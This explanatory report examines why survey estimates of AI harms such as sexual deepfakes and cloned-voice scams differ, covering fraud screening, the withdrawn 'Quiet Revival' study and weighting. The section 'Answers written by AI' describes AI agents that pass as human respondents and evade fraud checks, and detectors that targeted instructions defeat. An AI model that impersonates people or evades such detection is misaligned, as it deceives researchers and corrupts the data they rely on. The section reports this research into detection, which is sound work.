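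| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Same, ages 18–29 | 10% | 2% or less | 4% | 25% |
| Average effect of answer order | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump (actual result: Trump by about 2) | 0 | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

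Many of the 15 questions were about uncommon characteristics, so hardly any truthful person would say yes to ten of them. In an earlier Pew study with a similar list, only 1% to 2% of people in randomly recruited panels did. Removing people who fail the trap questions lowers the opt-in sample's rate to that level, but the comparison makes the trap questions look more effective than they are, because removing people who say yes to absurd questions is bound to reduce yes-saying.

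The effect of answer order is a more independent test. Attentive people should choose the same answer whatever the order, while careless ones favour the first option listed. Trap questions and prescreening each roughly halved this effect. They also reduced the share of irrelevant, meaningless or apparently AI-generated answers to an open question from 12% to 7% and 5%, respectively.

Voter-file matching made the estimates worse because it removed the wrong people. Only 49% of respondents agreed to give their name and address. Those who refused were mostly genuine, since only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, though perhaps not themselves. In a survey about scams, this method would probably distort the estimates further, because people who refuse to give a stranger their home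 address may also be harder to defraud.

The other methods have drawbacks as well. Prescreening rejected nearly half the sample, and nobody knows how many of the people it rejected were genuine. Its rejection rate was 13 percentage points higher for people with a high-school education or less than for college graduates, so a firm that relies on it has to correct for the difference by weighting.

Removing bogus respondents can make an estimate worse, as it did for the vote question. Before screening, the survey had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied, fairly close to the true result. Every screening method moved the estimate towards Harris and away from the truth. Genuine respondents in this sample leaned too far towards Harris, while people with obvious data-quality problems claimed to have backed Trump by about 30 points, so the two errors had largely cancelled. After the 2020 election,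 the same kind of respondent claimed to have voted for Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points, so Mercer suspects that many name the winner. An opt-in panel that matches an election result may therefore have done so by luck.

Between 6% and 10% of respondents in this sample said yes to something untrue, which implies a specificity of 90% to 94% and gives a rough idea of how much false answers could distort figures on AI harm. If an unscreened survey of the same people found a harm at 6%, the true figure could be zero. Hiya's 25% would fall to about 19% if specificity and sensitivity were both 90%, so bogus respondents alone are unlikely to explain it, and honest mistakes about what a cloned voice sounds like are probably the larger problem. The figure of 2.2% of people in ten countries who reported that someone had made intimate images of them is much less reliable, because a false-yes rate of 2.2%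 would produce it even if there were no victims.

An analyst can't apply one panel's error rate to another. Litman and colleagues cite estimates that 4% to 30% of respondents in online panels are problematic, and one study of inattention in which the figure reached 50%. Researchers therefore have to put trap questions in the same survey that measures the harm.

### The "Quiet Revival"

In April 2025, the Bible Society, a British Christian charity, reported in *The Quiet Revival* that the share of adults in England and Wales who were Christians and went to church at least monthly had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024. Among people aged 18 to 24, the share had risen from 4% to 16%, and it had reached 21% among men of that age. The figures came from YouGov surveys of 19,101 adults in 2018 and 13,146 in 2024, according to Christian Daily's *'Quiet Revival'*. A member of Parliament cited the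 report in the House of Commons as evidence that Christianity was not in decline.

Surveys based on random samples found no such rise in churchgoing. The research organisation NatCen runs the British Social Attitudes survey every year, drawing addresses at random from the national postcode file. Pew Research Center reported that in this survey, the share of adults who were monthly churchgoing Christians fell from 12% in 2018 to 9% in 2024, and from 8% to 6% among people under 35. NatCen's *No revival in sight*, which has the latest figures, reports that 5% of adults attended a Christian service weekly in 2025, down from 8% in 2018.

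One weakness of the British Social Attitudes survey is that it switched from interviews in people's homes to online questionnaires in 2020. People may be more willing to admit online that they don't go to church, which could explain part of the fall since 2018. But the switch can't explain why the survey shows no revival among young people afterwards. Weekly attendance among people under 35 stayed between 3% and 5% from 2021 to 2025.

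Critics also doubted that the YouGov figures were plausible. David Voas, a sociologist of religion at University College London, pointed out that growth on this scale would mean millions of new churchgoers whom nobody had noticed. The Bible Society stood by the figures. One of its researchers told the BBC that the team had reviewed the answers to roughly 100 questions and found them consistent and credible, and YouGov said it used identity checks, device fingerprinting and location tools, according to Christian Today's *YouGov to repeat ‘Quiet Revival’ study amid scrutiny*.

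YouGov then re-analysed the data with newer tools and found that some respondents were fraudulent. These respondents were concentrated in the groups that the survey had emphasised, and they got through because YouGov had not properly applied some of its anti-fraud measures. The Bible Society withdrew the report on March 26, 2026. YouGov put the effect on the main result at "a few points" in its *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*, while the entire reported rise was four points.

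A small number of fraudulent respondents could raise a true churchgoing rate of 8% to an estimated 12%. If all of them claimed to go to church, it would take about 570 of the 13,146 respondents, or 4.3%. If they answered at random, it would take about 9.5% of the sample.

The survey's quotas attracted more fraudulent respondents. To represent young people of each ethnic group, YouGov set a quota for every combination of age and ethnicity. Panels have few genuine members in some of these combinations, and people who want to earn rewards falsely claim to belong to them because they expect more invitations. A survey of AI harms with quotas for, say, young women from minority groups would run the same risk.

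Subtracting a constant would not have corrected the figures either. YouGov's estimate of monthly churchgoing was four points below the British Social Attitudes survey's in 2018 and three points above it in 2024. The British Social Attitudes figures also cover Scotland, but that hardly explains a seven-point swing.

Paul Williams, the Bible Society's chief executive, blamed YouGov for the mistake. Voas said that the society shared the responsibility because the findings had been "too good to be true", according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026). YouGov accepted full responsibility and confirmed that the society had asked about methodological problems but had no access to the fraud-detection tools. Organisations that buy surveys often lack this access. Reading the answers reveals little, since a person pretending to be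 a young churchgoer can answer consistently. A buyer's best protection is to compare the result with an independent source.

YouGov promised to repeat the survey, with fieldwork by early summer 2026. Williams said in Psephizo's *What has happened to the Quiet Revival?* that the society was also looking for firms to run random-sample surveys and would probably publish its next report in October. No results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

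### Answers written by AI

Trap questions catch bogus respondents because those respondents answer carelessly. The questions may miss an AI model that completes the survey, since it can easily work out that it should deny having visited a space station.

In November 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on an AI system he had built that could take online surveys by itself and pass the checks that survey firms commonly use. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response" (abstract, reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025).

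In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that AI poses challenges for surveys but argue that Westwood overstated them. They distinguish between a person who uses a chatbot to help write answers, an AI agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that joins a panel and takes surveys there without human involvement. In their view, Westwood demonstrated only the second. An agent inside a well-run panel would also need a believable account history and would have to get past checks on devices and on patterns across many surveys. They also object that nobody can test the results because Westwood did not release the code.

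Their distinction is useful, and no one has yet made the case that an agent can survive for long inside a managed panel. The complaint about the code is weaker, because a working tool for survey fraud should not be handed out freely. One of the five authors works at Prolific, a company that sells access to survey respondents, and another used to advise it. PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026, and the group then posted it unchanged.

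Measurements in real panels have so far found few AI agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a Prolific-funded study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not written by a human. Among 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, it flagged about 16%. The flagged responses were poor, while chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey did better than humans on nearly every measure. The researchers therefore suspect that the flagged responses came from older, scripted bots.

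Before using its detector, Prolific tested it on 125 surveys completed by AI systems and 124 completed by humans, and it made no mistakes. With so few tests, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.4% for either group. The study found that under 1% of responses came from AI, so every response it flagged could have been a false positive. The detector might also completely miss agents unlike the five it was tested on. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate on the study, noted that outsiders can't check the tool because Prolific hasn't made it available to them.

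Other evidence also suggests that few survey respondents are autonomous agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific's respondents passed a video-based attention check that only 17% of AI agents could pass. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people on several platforms and found no agents operating a browser.

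They did find people using chatbots to help them write, at rates from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) classed about 31% of crowdsourced answers collected after 2022 as AI-generated. It also ran its detectors on older answers, which is a sensible check for false positives because those answers were written before chatbots were widely available.

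These shares do not translate directly into errors in a prevalence figure, because someone who asks a chatbot to polish a paragraph may still answer a yes-or-no question truthfully. In Mercer's data from 2024, only 1% of written answers looked AI-generated, compared with the 18% of respondents who failed a trap question. Mercer warns, however, that the survey may have missed subtler AI-generated answers.

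Agents that answer the whole questionnaire would cause a different kind of error. They have received no phone calls, so all their answers about deepfake calls are invented. Today's bogus respondents lean towards yes, but agents might instead give the answers their model predicts for a typical person, and those predictions may be learned from published figures such as "one in four". New surveys would then partly repeat old ones, and their agreement would look like confirmation. No study has yet shown this happening with AI harms.

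*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing text detectors easily caught plain chatbot answers but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent. Combining several cues from the agents' behaviour worked considerably better, although targeted instructions to the agent could remove any single cue. Andrew Gordon, who led the Prolific study, told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting the situation even a couple of months ahead.

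Random recruitment avoids much of this problem by limiting how much people can earn from fraud. In Pew Research Center's interview, Kennedy says that someone with five AI-run accounts on opt-in panels, each completing 200 surveys a day for a dollar apiece, could make $30,000 a month. Kennedy contrasts this with a member of Pew's own panel, who has a single account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and receives about $11 for each, so using an AI would bring in about $22 a month.

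## Surveys of sexual deepfakes and voice scams, and why their figures differ

Five surveys published between 2024 and 2026 asked people about sexual or abusive deepfakes, and their results range from about 1% to 44%. The results differ mostly because the surveys counted different things. False answers explain only part of the gap, and it is too wide to be due to chance. Counting only respondents who reported a deepfake of themselves, as nearly as the five questions allow, narrows the range to about 1% to 6%.

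### How the surveys found people

The 2.2% figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024). For that study, YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults from its panels in ten countries in May and June 2023, filling quotas for age, gender and region. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 online for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025).

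Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families, hired the communications firm Burson to survey 1,314 American teenagers in late 2025. Burson recruited them through several opt-in panels (Common Sense Media, *Teens in the AI Era*, 2026). The invitation went to a parent, who gave consent and then handed the device to the teenager.

Incogni's *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026) describes an online survey of 10,000 women, with quotas for age, ethnicity and place of residence. Incogni, a company that removes people's personal data from the web, worked with the National Organization for Women (NOW). UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) describes household surveys in 11 countries. UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, ran them with the police organisation INTERPOL, ECPAT International (a network against the sexual exploitation of children)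 and the polling firm Ipsos.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Period | Result | Published claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults in 10 countries; panel with quotas | Whether abusive altered images of them included a deepfake video | Since age 18 | 2.2% | 2.2% reported being victims |
| Thorn | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20; online | Whether, to their knowledge, someone had made deepfake nudes of them | Ever | 6% | 1 in 17 teens |
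| Common Sense Media | 1,314 Americans aged 13–17; opt-in panels with quotas | "Have you ever seen sexual content that you believed was AI-generated?" | Ever | 44% | "Almost half of teens" |
| Incogni | 10,000 US women; web survey with quotas | Whether they had experienced online harassment and, if so, which of 17 kinds | Ever | 27% harassed, about 1% through deepfakes | Abuse is "escalating" |
| UNICEF | About 1,000 internet-using children aged 12–17 in each of 11 countries; household survey | Whether someone had turned images of them into sexual deepfakes | Past year | Up to 1 in 25, depending on the country | At least 1.2 million children |

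Common Sense Media, Incogni and UNICEF all describe their samples as "nationally representative", but they mean different things by it. UNICEF's sampling design aimed to cover 91% to 100% of each country, and children could take part without having joined a panel. Incogni set quotas to match the US population on age, ethnicity and place of residence. Common Sense Media weighted its volunteers to match the census on similar characteristics. A panel of teenagers can match the census on all these characteristics and still contain too many or too few victims of deepfakes, because the census doesn't count victims.

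Common Sense Media also gives a margin of error of ±2.7 points. This is exactly what the formula for a simple random sample of 1,314 people produces, but the sample wasn't random. The margin also leaves out the precision lost through weighting. Common Sense Media reports a completion rate of 20%, which it defines as completed surveys divided by people invited, but the 6,666 people in the denominator had already clicked into the survey. It doesn't say how many parents saw the invitation and ignored it. A parent whose daughter has been through this might refuse on her behalf, or might be especially keen for her to answer, so the participation ratio could be below or above 1.

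### Seen, heard of or suffered

In the Common Sense Media survey, 44% of teenagers had seen sexual content that they believed came from AI. The definition included pictures of people in revealing clothing, and 76% of those who had seen such content had seen it featuring fictional characters. *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know*, Fowler's article for Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, stated that 44% had seen "fake nudes and other sexualized AI imagery", without saying that its AI origin was the teenagers' belief.

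Of the 586 teenagers who had seen AI-generated sexual content, 24% had seen it depicting themselves or someone they knew, which is about 11% of all the teenagers surveyed. In the headline of its press release, Common Sense Media (2026) wrote that almost half of teens had seen such material "and almost a quarter have seen it depicting themselves or someone they know". Most readers would take both figures as shares of all teens, which more than doubles the second one. The California School Boards Association's *New survey highlights teen struggles with AI-generated sexually explicit material* repeats the sentence nearly word for word. On its web page for the report, Common Sense Media correctly gave the figure as one in four "of those who have seen" the material.

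The same press release says that among teens who have made AI pornography or know someone who has, 63% "have created" it depicting themselves or people they know. But Burson had asked what "you or others" had created, so a girl who knew that a boy in her class had made an image of another classmate would count towards the 63%, though she had made nothing. Only 8% of all the teenagers said they had made any AI-generated sexual content. Thorn's figure is 2%, and much of the difference is probably because Thorn counted only deepfake nudes of another person, while Common Sense Media also counted fictional characters and pictures that teenagers made of themselves.

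In the Common Sense Media survey, 11% of those 586 teenagers, or about 5% of the whole sample, had seen AI-generated sexual content of themselves. This is the survey's closest measure of how many teenagers were victims. The 5% is close to Thorn's 6%, but it includes teenagers who made the image themselves and misses those who had heard about an image of themselves without seeing it.

### Counting one victim many times

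McAfee, which sells antivirus software, reported in 2023 that one in four people had experienced an AI voice scam. That figure adds the 10% of respondents who said they had been targeted to the 15% who said someone they knew had been. The 25% may be accurate as the share who had been targeted or knew someone who had, but the prevalence is at most 10%, the share who reported a scam against themselves.

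Surveys that ask whether people know of a victim give figures far above prevalence, because many respondents can know of the same victim. In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey made fake nude images of more than 30 girls at the school. If the school had 1,500 pupils, about 2% of them were victims, yet nearly every pupil could truthfully report having heard of one. Common Sense Media cites a Center for Democracy and Technology poll in which 12% of high school students had heard of sexual deepfakes depicting someone associated with their school. A few dozen victims in each of a modest number of schools would be enough to produce that result.

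If a share $p$ of people are victims, and each respondent would hear about the experiences of $m$ other people, then:

$$\text{share who know a victim} = 1-(1-p)^m$$

Suppose victims are spread evenly through the population. If 1% of people are victims and each respondent knows 30 people, 26% of respondents know a victim. McAfee's figure of 15% would fit a prevalence of 3.2% if each respondent hears from five others, but only 0.16% if each hears from a hundred. Epidemiologists use answers about acquaintances to estimate the size of hidden groups, but they also ask how many people each respondent knows.

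The formula gives a rough check on surveys that asked both questions. If 10% of people had been targets of a voice scam, McAfee's finding that 15% knew another target implies that the average person would have heard about the experiences of only one or two others. That is hard to believe, because people usually enjoy telling their friends about a strange phone call, so some of the 10% were probably mistaken. Thorn found that 6% of its respondents had been targets of deepfake nudes and 13% personally knew someone who had been a target while under 18. This implies that the average respondent would have heard about the experiences of two or three others, which is believable because people are less likely to talk about a humiliating image.

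Answers about other people also tend to be stated with more certainty when later sources cite them. In 2023, Thorn asked 1,040 minors whether they believed that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children, and 11% said yes. Common Sense Media describes this result as one in ten minors "personally knowing" someone who had done it.

### Definitions and periods

Umbach and colleagues counted only deepfake videos. They asked respondents who reported abuse involving digitally altered images whether the material included a video, and then whether the video was a deepfake. Someone whose classmate had run a photograph through a "nudify" app would not count, although these apps are now among the easiest ways to make such material. The researchers also left out people who answered "don't know". But their 2.2% includes people who had only received a threat, and 1.2% said that someone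 had created a deepfake of them.

Incogni defined a deepfake as AI content that shows "real or non-existent people in unfavorable ways", so a mocking picture of someone clothed would qualify. However, it asked a woman about deepfakes only if she had already said that she had experienced online harassment. A woman who had learned of a fake nude of herself but thought of it as blackmail or betrayal rather than harassment might have answered no and never reached the deepfake question.

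Despite these differences, the two surveys nearly agree about adult women. In the ten-country survey, 0.7% of women said that someone had created a deepfake of them and 1.0% said that someone had shared one. Incogni's figure is about 1%. This agreement is weak evidence that either survey is right. Both sampled people who answer online surveys, and if 1% of respondents in each wrongly answered yes, the two results would be roughly the same.

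Surveys of intimate image abuse differed in their definitions before AI was involved. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reviews earlier studies of how many people have had real intimate images shared without their consent, with estimates ranging from 1.1% to 28.5%. Some studies asked only about images posted online, while others included texts and emails. Several relied on convenience samples such as university students.

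For voice scams, the published shares are 10% for McAfee in 2023, and 25% for Hiya's American respondents and 29.7% for Truecaller's in 2026. Voice cloning became much cheaper in between, so a rise is plausible. But differing definitions could also explain some of the gap, since Truecaller's question also covered cloned voices of celebrities and public figures. Pew and AP-NORC asked about scams of every kind, so their surveys can't be used to check the AI figures.

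The difference between "ever" and "in the past year" matters less for sexual deepfakes than for most harms, because the technology is new. Umbach and colleagues date consumer deepfakes to late 2017, so when YouGov asked in 2023 about experiences "since age 18", the question covered less than six years of deepfakes. A 14-year-old who answered Thorn's survey in 2024 had faced most of the risk in the previous year or two. UNICEF's figure of one in 25 over a single year and Thorn's 6% over a lifetime are therefore more comparable than they look, although they come from different countries.

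Incogni measured change by asking women whether they had ever experienced online harassment. The share who said they had rose from 23% to 27% in a year, which Incogni called a 17% increase in reported abuse. For the lifetime share to rise that much, about one in 19 of the women who had never been harassed would have needed a first experience within twelve months. That is possible, but the share choosing "I prefer not to answer" also fell by about two points, so greater willingness to answer could account for up to half of the rise, as Incogni partly acknowledges. Reports of deepfakes fell slightly over the same year, which the title does not mention.

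### What respondents can't know

Surveys about AI harm ask people to identify the technology behind something that happened to them, and people are bad at this. Umbach and colleagues cite experiments in which participants could not reliably spot fake faces, videos or speech. In one of them, participants still believed they could. Incogni concedes that victims may not always be able to tell whether someone used AI against them.

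Honest mistakes alone can inflate an estimate severalfold. Suppose that 3% of adults received a cloned-voice call and that 70% of those recognised it as AI. Suppose also that 40% of everyone else received an ordinary scam call from a live impostor or a recording, and that one in five of them wrongly concluded that the voice was a clone. Then 2.1% of adults would correctly report a clone and 7.8% would do so mistakenly, so the survey estimate would be 9.9%, about the same as McAfee's 10%. These inputs are invented but not extreme. Ordinary scam calls are so common that even a modest rate of misjudgement produces more false reports than true ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction would remove the error if anyone knew how well people judge voices on real calls. Laboratory tests are a poor guide to this because their participants know that some of the voices are fake.

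The larger problem with sexual images is that victims may never find out about them. Someone who makes a deepfake for private use has no reason to tell the person in it, and people who trade such images often do so in closed groups. Of the 24 young people who told Thorn they had made deepfake nudes of others, 27% (six or seven people) said they had never shared them. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but the answers support Thorn's view that victims' reports understate the harm.

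In the ten-country survey, 1.3% of respondents reported that someone had posted or sent a deepfake of them, but only 1.2% reported that someone had created one. The true share for creation must be at least as high as the share for posting, because a deepfake has to exist before anyone can post it. Since 2.2% reported at least one of creation, posting and threats, nearly half of the apparent victims did not say that anyone had created a deepfake of them. Some may have faced an empty threat, and others may have read "created" as asking whether they knew the creator. Careless answers would also produce this pattern. The survey therefore measures deepfakes that came to the respondent's attention, with some noise.

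### Shame and silence

Victims who know about the abuse may not disclose it. In the same ten-country survey, Umbach, Henry and Beard asked victims of any kind of image-based sexual abuse what they had done about it. Of these, 38.8% had reported it, 14.3% had told someone without reporting it, 30.9% had told nobody and 15.9% would not say. Embarrassment was among the most common reasons for silence in two earlier studies that they review.

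Children are at least as unlikely to report abuse. Across 21 countries, UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) found that children told nobody about more than four in ten cases of sexual abuse through digital technology. They took less than 1% of cases to the police, a social worker or a helpline. Shame is only part of the explanation, since the most common reason was not knowing where to go or whom to tell. In Thorn's *2025 youth perspectives on online safety*, one in five American minors who had faced an online sexual interaction had told nobody.

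An analyst can't use these shares to correct a prevalence estimate, because they describe people who reported the abuse in the survey but kept it from friends and police. People who didn't report it in the survey either aren't in the data, so dividing 2.2% by the share who told someone would be meaningless.

Refusals give at least some idea of the range. When Thorn asked minors in 2023 whether friends or classmates had made AI nudes, 11% said yes and 10% chose "prefer not to say". The true share of minors who believed this could therefore have been anywhere from 11% to 21%, even if everyone who answered was honest.

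How a survey reaches people also affects what they admit. In Common Sense Media's survey, a parent read a form explaining the subject and then handed the child the device to answer on. UNICEF questioned both children and parents or caregivers at home. Some children told UNICEF Innocenti's interviewers that they had kept quiet for fear of losing their devices, which is a reason to say no when a parent is in the next room. An adult who answers YouGov alone has less to fear, so the setting could explain part of the difference between adult and child figures, although nobody has measured how much.

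Shame may also distort comparisons between groups. In the ten-country survey, 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said someone had made a deepfake of them, although researchers who study deepfake videos find mostly women in them. Umbach and colleagues suggest that the women in online videos are largely actors and musicians, who rarely answer surveys, and that blackmailers may more often target men with images that never appear publicly. Women may also have been more likely to leave the survey or answer no. Careless answering alone is a weaker explanation, because people who tick boxes at random would make the rates for men and women similar unless most of them claimed to be men.

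The opt-in surveys include both victims who don't disclose what happened and people who falsely answer yes, in unknown proportions. A household survey has fewer bogus respondents, so undisclosed cases account for a larger share of its error.

### From a survey share to 1.2 million children

UNICEF's statement says that at least 1.2 million children "disclosed" that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Its interviewers spoke to about 11,000 children, so the number who disclosed anything was at most a few hundred. The 1.2 million is a projection. For each country, UNICEF took the share of respondents who said yes and applied it to the number of children who use the internet, then added up the countries:

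$$\text{children affected} = \sum_{\text{countries}} \text{children aged 12–17} \times \text{share online} \times \text{share who said yes}$$

The 2024 population figures come from the United Nations, and the share of children online is an estimate. In a country with 10 million internet-using children, each of the 1,000 respondents represents 10,000 children. If ten respondents misunderstood the question and wrongly answered yes, the estimate would rise by 100,000 victims.

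UNICEF's statement gives no margin of error, but a rough calculation can supply one. Suppose that 30 children in each country, or 3% of respondents, said yes. If all 11 countries had the same number of children online, the total would rest on 330 yes answers, and the margin from sampling error alone would be about 11%, or 1.07 million to 1.33 million. If one very populous country supplied nearly all the victims, the total would rest on only 30 yes answers, and the margin would be about 35%, or 780,000 to 1.62 million. The real margin lies between these extremes, because this round of the research covered Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan as well as small countries such as Armenia and Montenegro, which hardly affect the total.

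The margin is usually even wider in household surveys, because interviewers visit several homes in the same neighbourhood and neighbours tend to be similar. If this doubled the variance, a common rule of thumb, the two margins would become 15% and 50%. Errors in the estimated share of children online add further uncertainty.

UNICEF's "at least 1.2 million" therefore rests on a judgement about hidden cases. Given sampling error alone, the true number could easily be lower, but UNICEF can reasonably argue that the survey missed children who never learned of an image or would not admit to one. Mistaken yes answers, however, inflate the estimate. If 1% of unaffected children wrongly said yes and the observed share was 3%, about a third of the 1.2 million would not be victims.

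UNICEF Innocenti used the same kind of projection for a larger claim, that 20 million children in 21 countries suffered some form of sexual exploitation or abuse through digital technology "in a single year". The surveys asked children about the past year but ran between 2020 and 2025, so the total combines experiences from periods up to five years apart. One in five respondents reported such abuse, so the sampling error is proportionally much smaller than for deepfakes. The figure is usable as an estimate of typical scale, but not as a total for any particular year.

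## Weighting an opt-in sample to match the population

Pollsters usually weight the results of an opt-in survey before publishing them, counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. Common Sense Media, for example, matched its teenage volunteers to the census. Weighting corrects the error caused by the wrong mix of those characteristics, but it doesn't remove other differences between volunteers and everyone else. When researchers checked opt-in surveys against official figures, most of the error usually remained after weighting.

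### Quotas, raking, propensity weights and matching

Quota sampling adjusts the sample while the survey is running. The firm decides how many people of each type it wants and turns away volunteers of that type once it has enough. In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, Mercer and Lau (2023) gave three opt-in suppliers the same quotas, based on a large Census Bureau survey. Men aged 18 to 44 had to make up 22.8% of each sample, for example, and people with no education beyond high school 38.6%. Quotas don't control which members of each group take part.

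Raking adjusts the sample after the interviews and needs only the population total for each characteristic separately. Suppose 1,000 people respond: 350 women with degrees, 250 women without, 150 men with degrees and 250 men without. In the population, 52% are women and 30% have degrees. The analyst first weights the women down and the men up until the shares of each sex match the population, then does the same for education. Adjusting for education changes the shares of men and women again, so the analyst repeats both steps until neither changes the weights much.

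| | Women (target 52%) | Graduates (target 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sample | 60% | 50% |
| After adjusting for sex | 52% | 48.3% |
| After adjusting for education | 48.2% | 30% |
| After adjusting for sex again | 52% | 30.7% |

Raking matches the totals for each characteristic but not for combinations of characteristics. In this example, women with degrees end up as 20% of the weighted sample, even if their true share is 16%. An analyst who knows the true share can add it as another target.

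Propensity weighting needs a reference survey, one that researchers trust to represent the population and that includes the same background questions as the opt-in survey. Pew Research Center runs one every year. For the latest, described in its *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026), the research firm SSRS mailed invitations to randomly selected addresses, and 5,511 adults took part. Nearly half answered on paper, so the survey reaches people who would not join an online panel.

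The analyst pools the reference survey with the opt-in sample and fits a model that predicts which of the two each person came from, based on their characteristics. An opt-in respondent's weight is the probability of coming from the reference survey divided by the probability of coming from the opt-in sample. For example, if the two samples are the same size, there might be 30 women over 65 who rarely go online in the reference survey and 10 in the opt-in sample. The probabilities for this group are 75% and 25%, so each of these women in the opt-in sample gets a weight of 3.

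Matching also starts from a reference dataset but discards volunteers instead of reweighting them. The analyst draws a target sample from the reference data, finds the most similar volunteer for each person in it, and drops the rest. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, matched to a target sample of 1,500 people, so when they started with 8,000 volunteers they discarded 6,500. If no volunteer resembles a person in the target sample, the closest match may be poor.

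### The assumption the methods share

All of these methods assume that, among people with the same weighting characteristics, those who experienced the harm are as likely to join the sample as those who did not. The participation ratio must therefore be 1 within every group. The overall ratio can still be far from 1, provided that the weighting characteristics account for all of the difference in participation.

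Suppose that young adults are 20% of the population but 40% of an opt-in sample, and that 6% of the young respondents and 1% of the others report a harm. The raw figure is 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 1%, or 3%. Weighting counts each young respondent as half a person and each of the others as one and a third, which gives 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2%.

Now suppose that victims were three times as likely as other people of the same age to join. If $s$ is the share of a group's respondents who report the harm and $k$ is the participation ratio, the true prevalence in that group is:

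$$p = \frac{s}{s + k(1-s)}$$

| | Share of sample | Share of population | Report the harm | True prevalence if $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults | 40% | 20% | 6% | 2.1% |
| Everyone else | 60% | 80% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Total | | | 3% raw, 2% weighted | 0.7% |

The weighted figure is nearly three times the true one. Nobody could detect this from the survey, because the weighted share of young adults and the answers are the same whether $k$ is 1 or 3. Even with a $k$ of 1.6, the ratio that would explain the Facebook survey's error on vaccination after weighting, the true prevalence would be only 1.3%.

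Weighting can also make an estimate worse. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, describe a political survey in which few people with little education respond, and those who do are unusually interested in politics. Weighting by education gives these respondents more influence, so the survey overstates political interest even more. The same could happen in a survey about online scams if the panel's less educated members spend far more time online than other people with the same schooling.

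Mercer and colleagues found that weighting by education increased the errors on questions about personal finances in their 2016 data. Their volunteers were poorer than the public but also better educated. People with postgraduate degrees were overrepresented by 6 percentage points, and people in households earning $100,000 or more were underrepresented by about 8. Weighting by education reduced the influence of graduates, who tend to earn more, so the weighted sample looked even poorer than the raw one.

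### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate less stable, because it depends more on a few people. Kish's effective sample size gives the approximate loss. If $w$ is each respondent's weight:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

With 1,000 respondents, the weights of 0.5 and 1.33 in the example give an effective sample size of 857. If young adults had been only 5% of the sample, each would have counted as four people, and the effective size would have been 679. One young adult wrongly answering yes would then add 0.4 percentage points to the estimate, which is a lot when the weighted total is 2%. Analysts often cap the largest weights to limit this, but then the weighted sample no longer fully matches the population.

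In Mercer and colleagues' tests with 2,000 respondents, the most effective weighting methods widened the average margin of error from ±1.3 points to ±1.9, roughly as much as discarding half the interviews would have. The bias that remained after weighting averaged more than 6 points, so even a correctly calculated margin of error covers only the smaller part of the total error.

### Tests against official figures

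Researchers test weighting by asking volunteers about things that governments have measured well, such as smoking or home ownership. In 2004 and 2005, nine firms each gave the same questionnaire to about 1,000 American adults. Two used random samples, one by telephone and one online, and seven used opt-in samples of volunteers. Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing the Accuracy of RDD Telephone Surveys and Internet Surveys*, weighted all nine surveys the same way and compared them with official figures on 13 items not used for weighting. The average error was 2.9 percentage points for the telephone survey and 3.4 for the random online survey, compared with 4.5 to 6.6 for the seven opt-in surveys.

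Weighting clearly improved only two of the seven opt-in surveys. One more may have improved slightly, one may have become slightly worse, and the other three hardly changed. Quotas did not guarantee accuracy either, since one of the three surveys that used them was the least accurate of the seven. Errors on a single behaviour could be large. For example, a government health survey implied that about 22% of adults smoked, while the weighted telephone survey gave 24% and the weighted opt-in surveys gave between 28% and 40%.

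Mercer and colleagues tested whether better weighting would help. They collected over 30,000 interviews from three opt-in suppliers in 2016 and tried raking, matching and propensity weighting, alone and in combination, on 24 benchmarks. They ran each method once with basic demographics alone and once with four political variables added: party, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian.

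| | Average bias |
|---|---|
| No weighting | 8.4 points |
| Demographics only | about 7.6 points |
| Demographics and political variables, raking | 6.3 points |
| Demographics and political variables, best method | 6.0 points |

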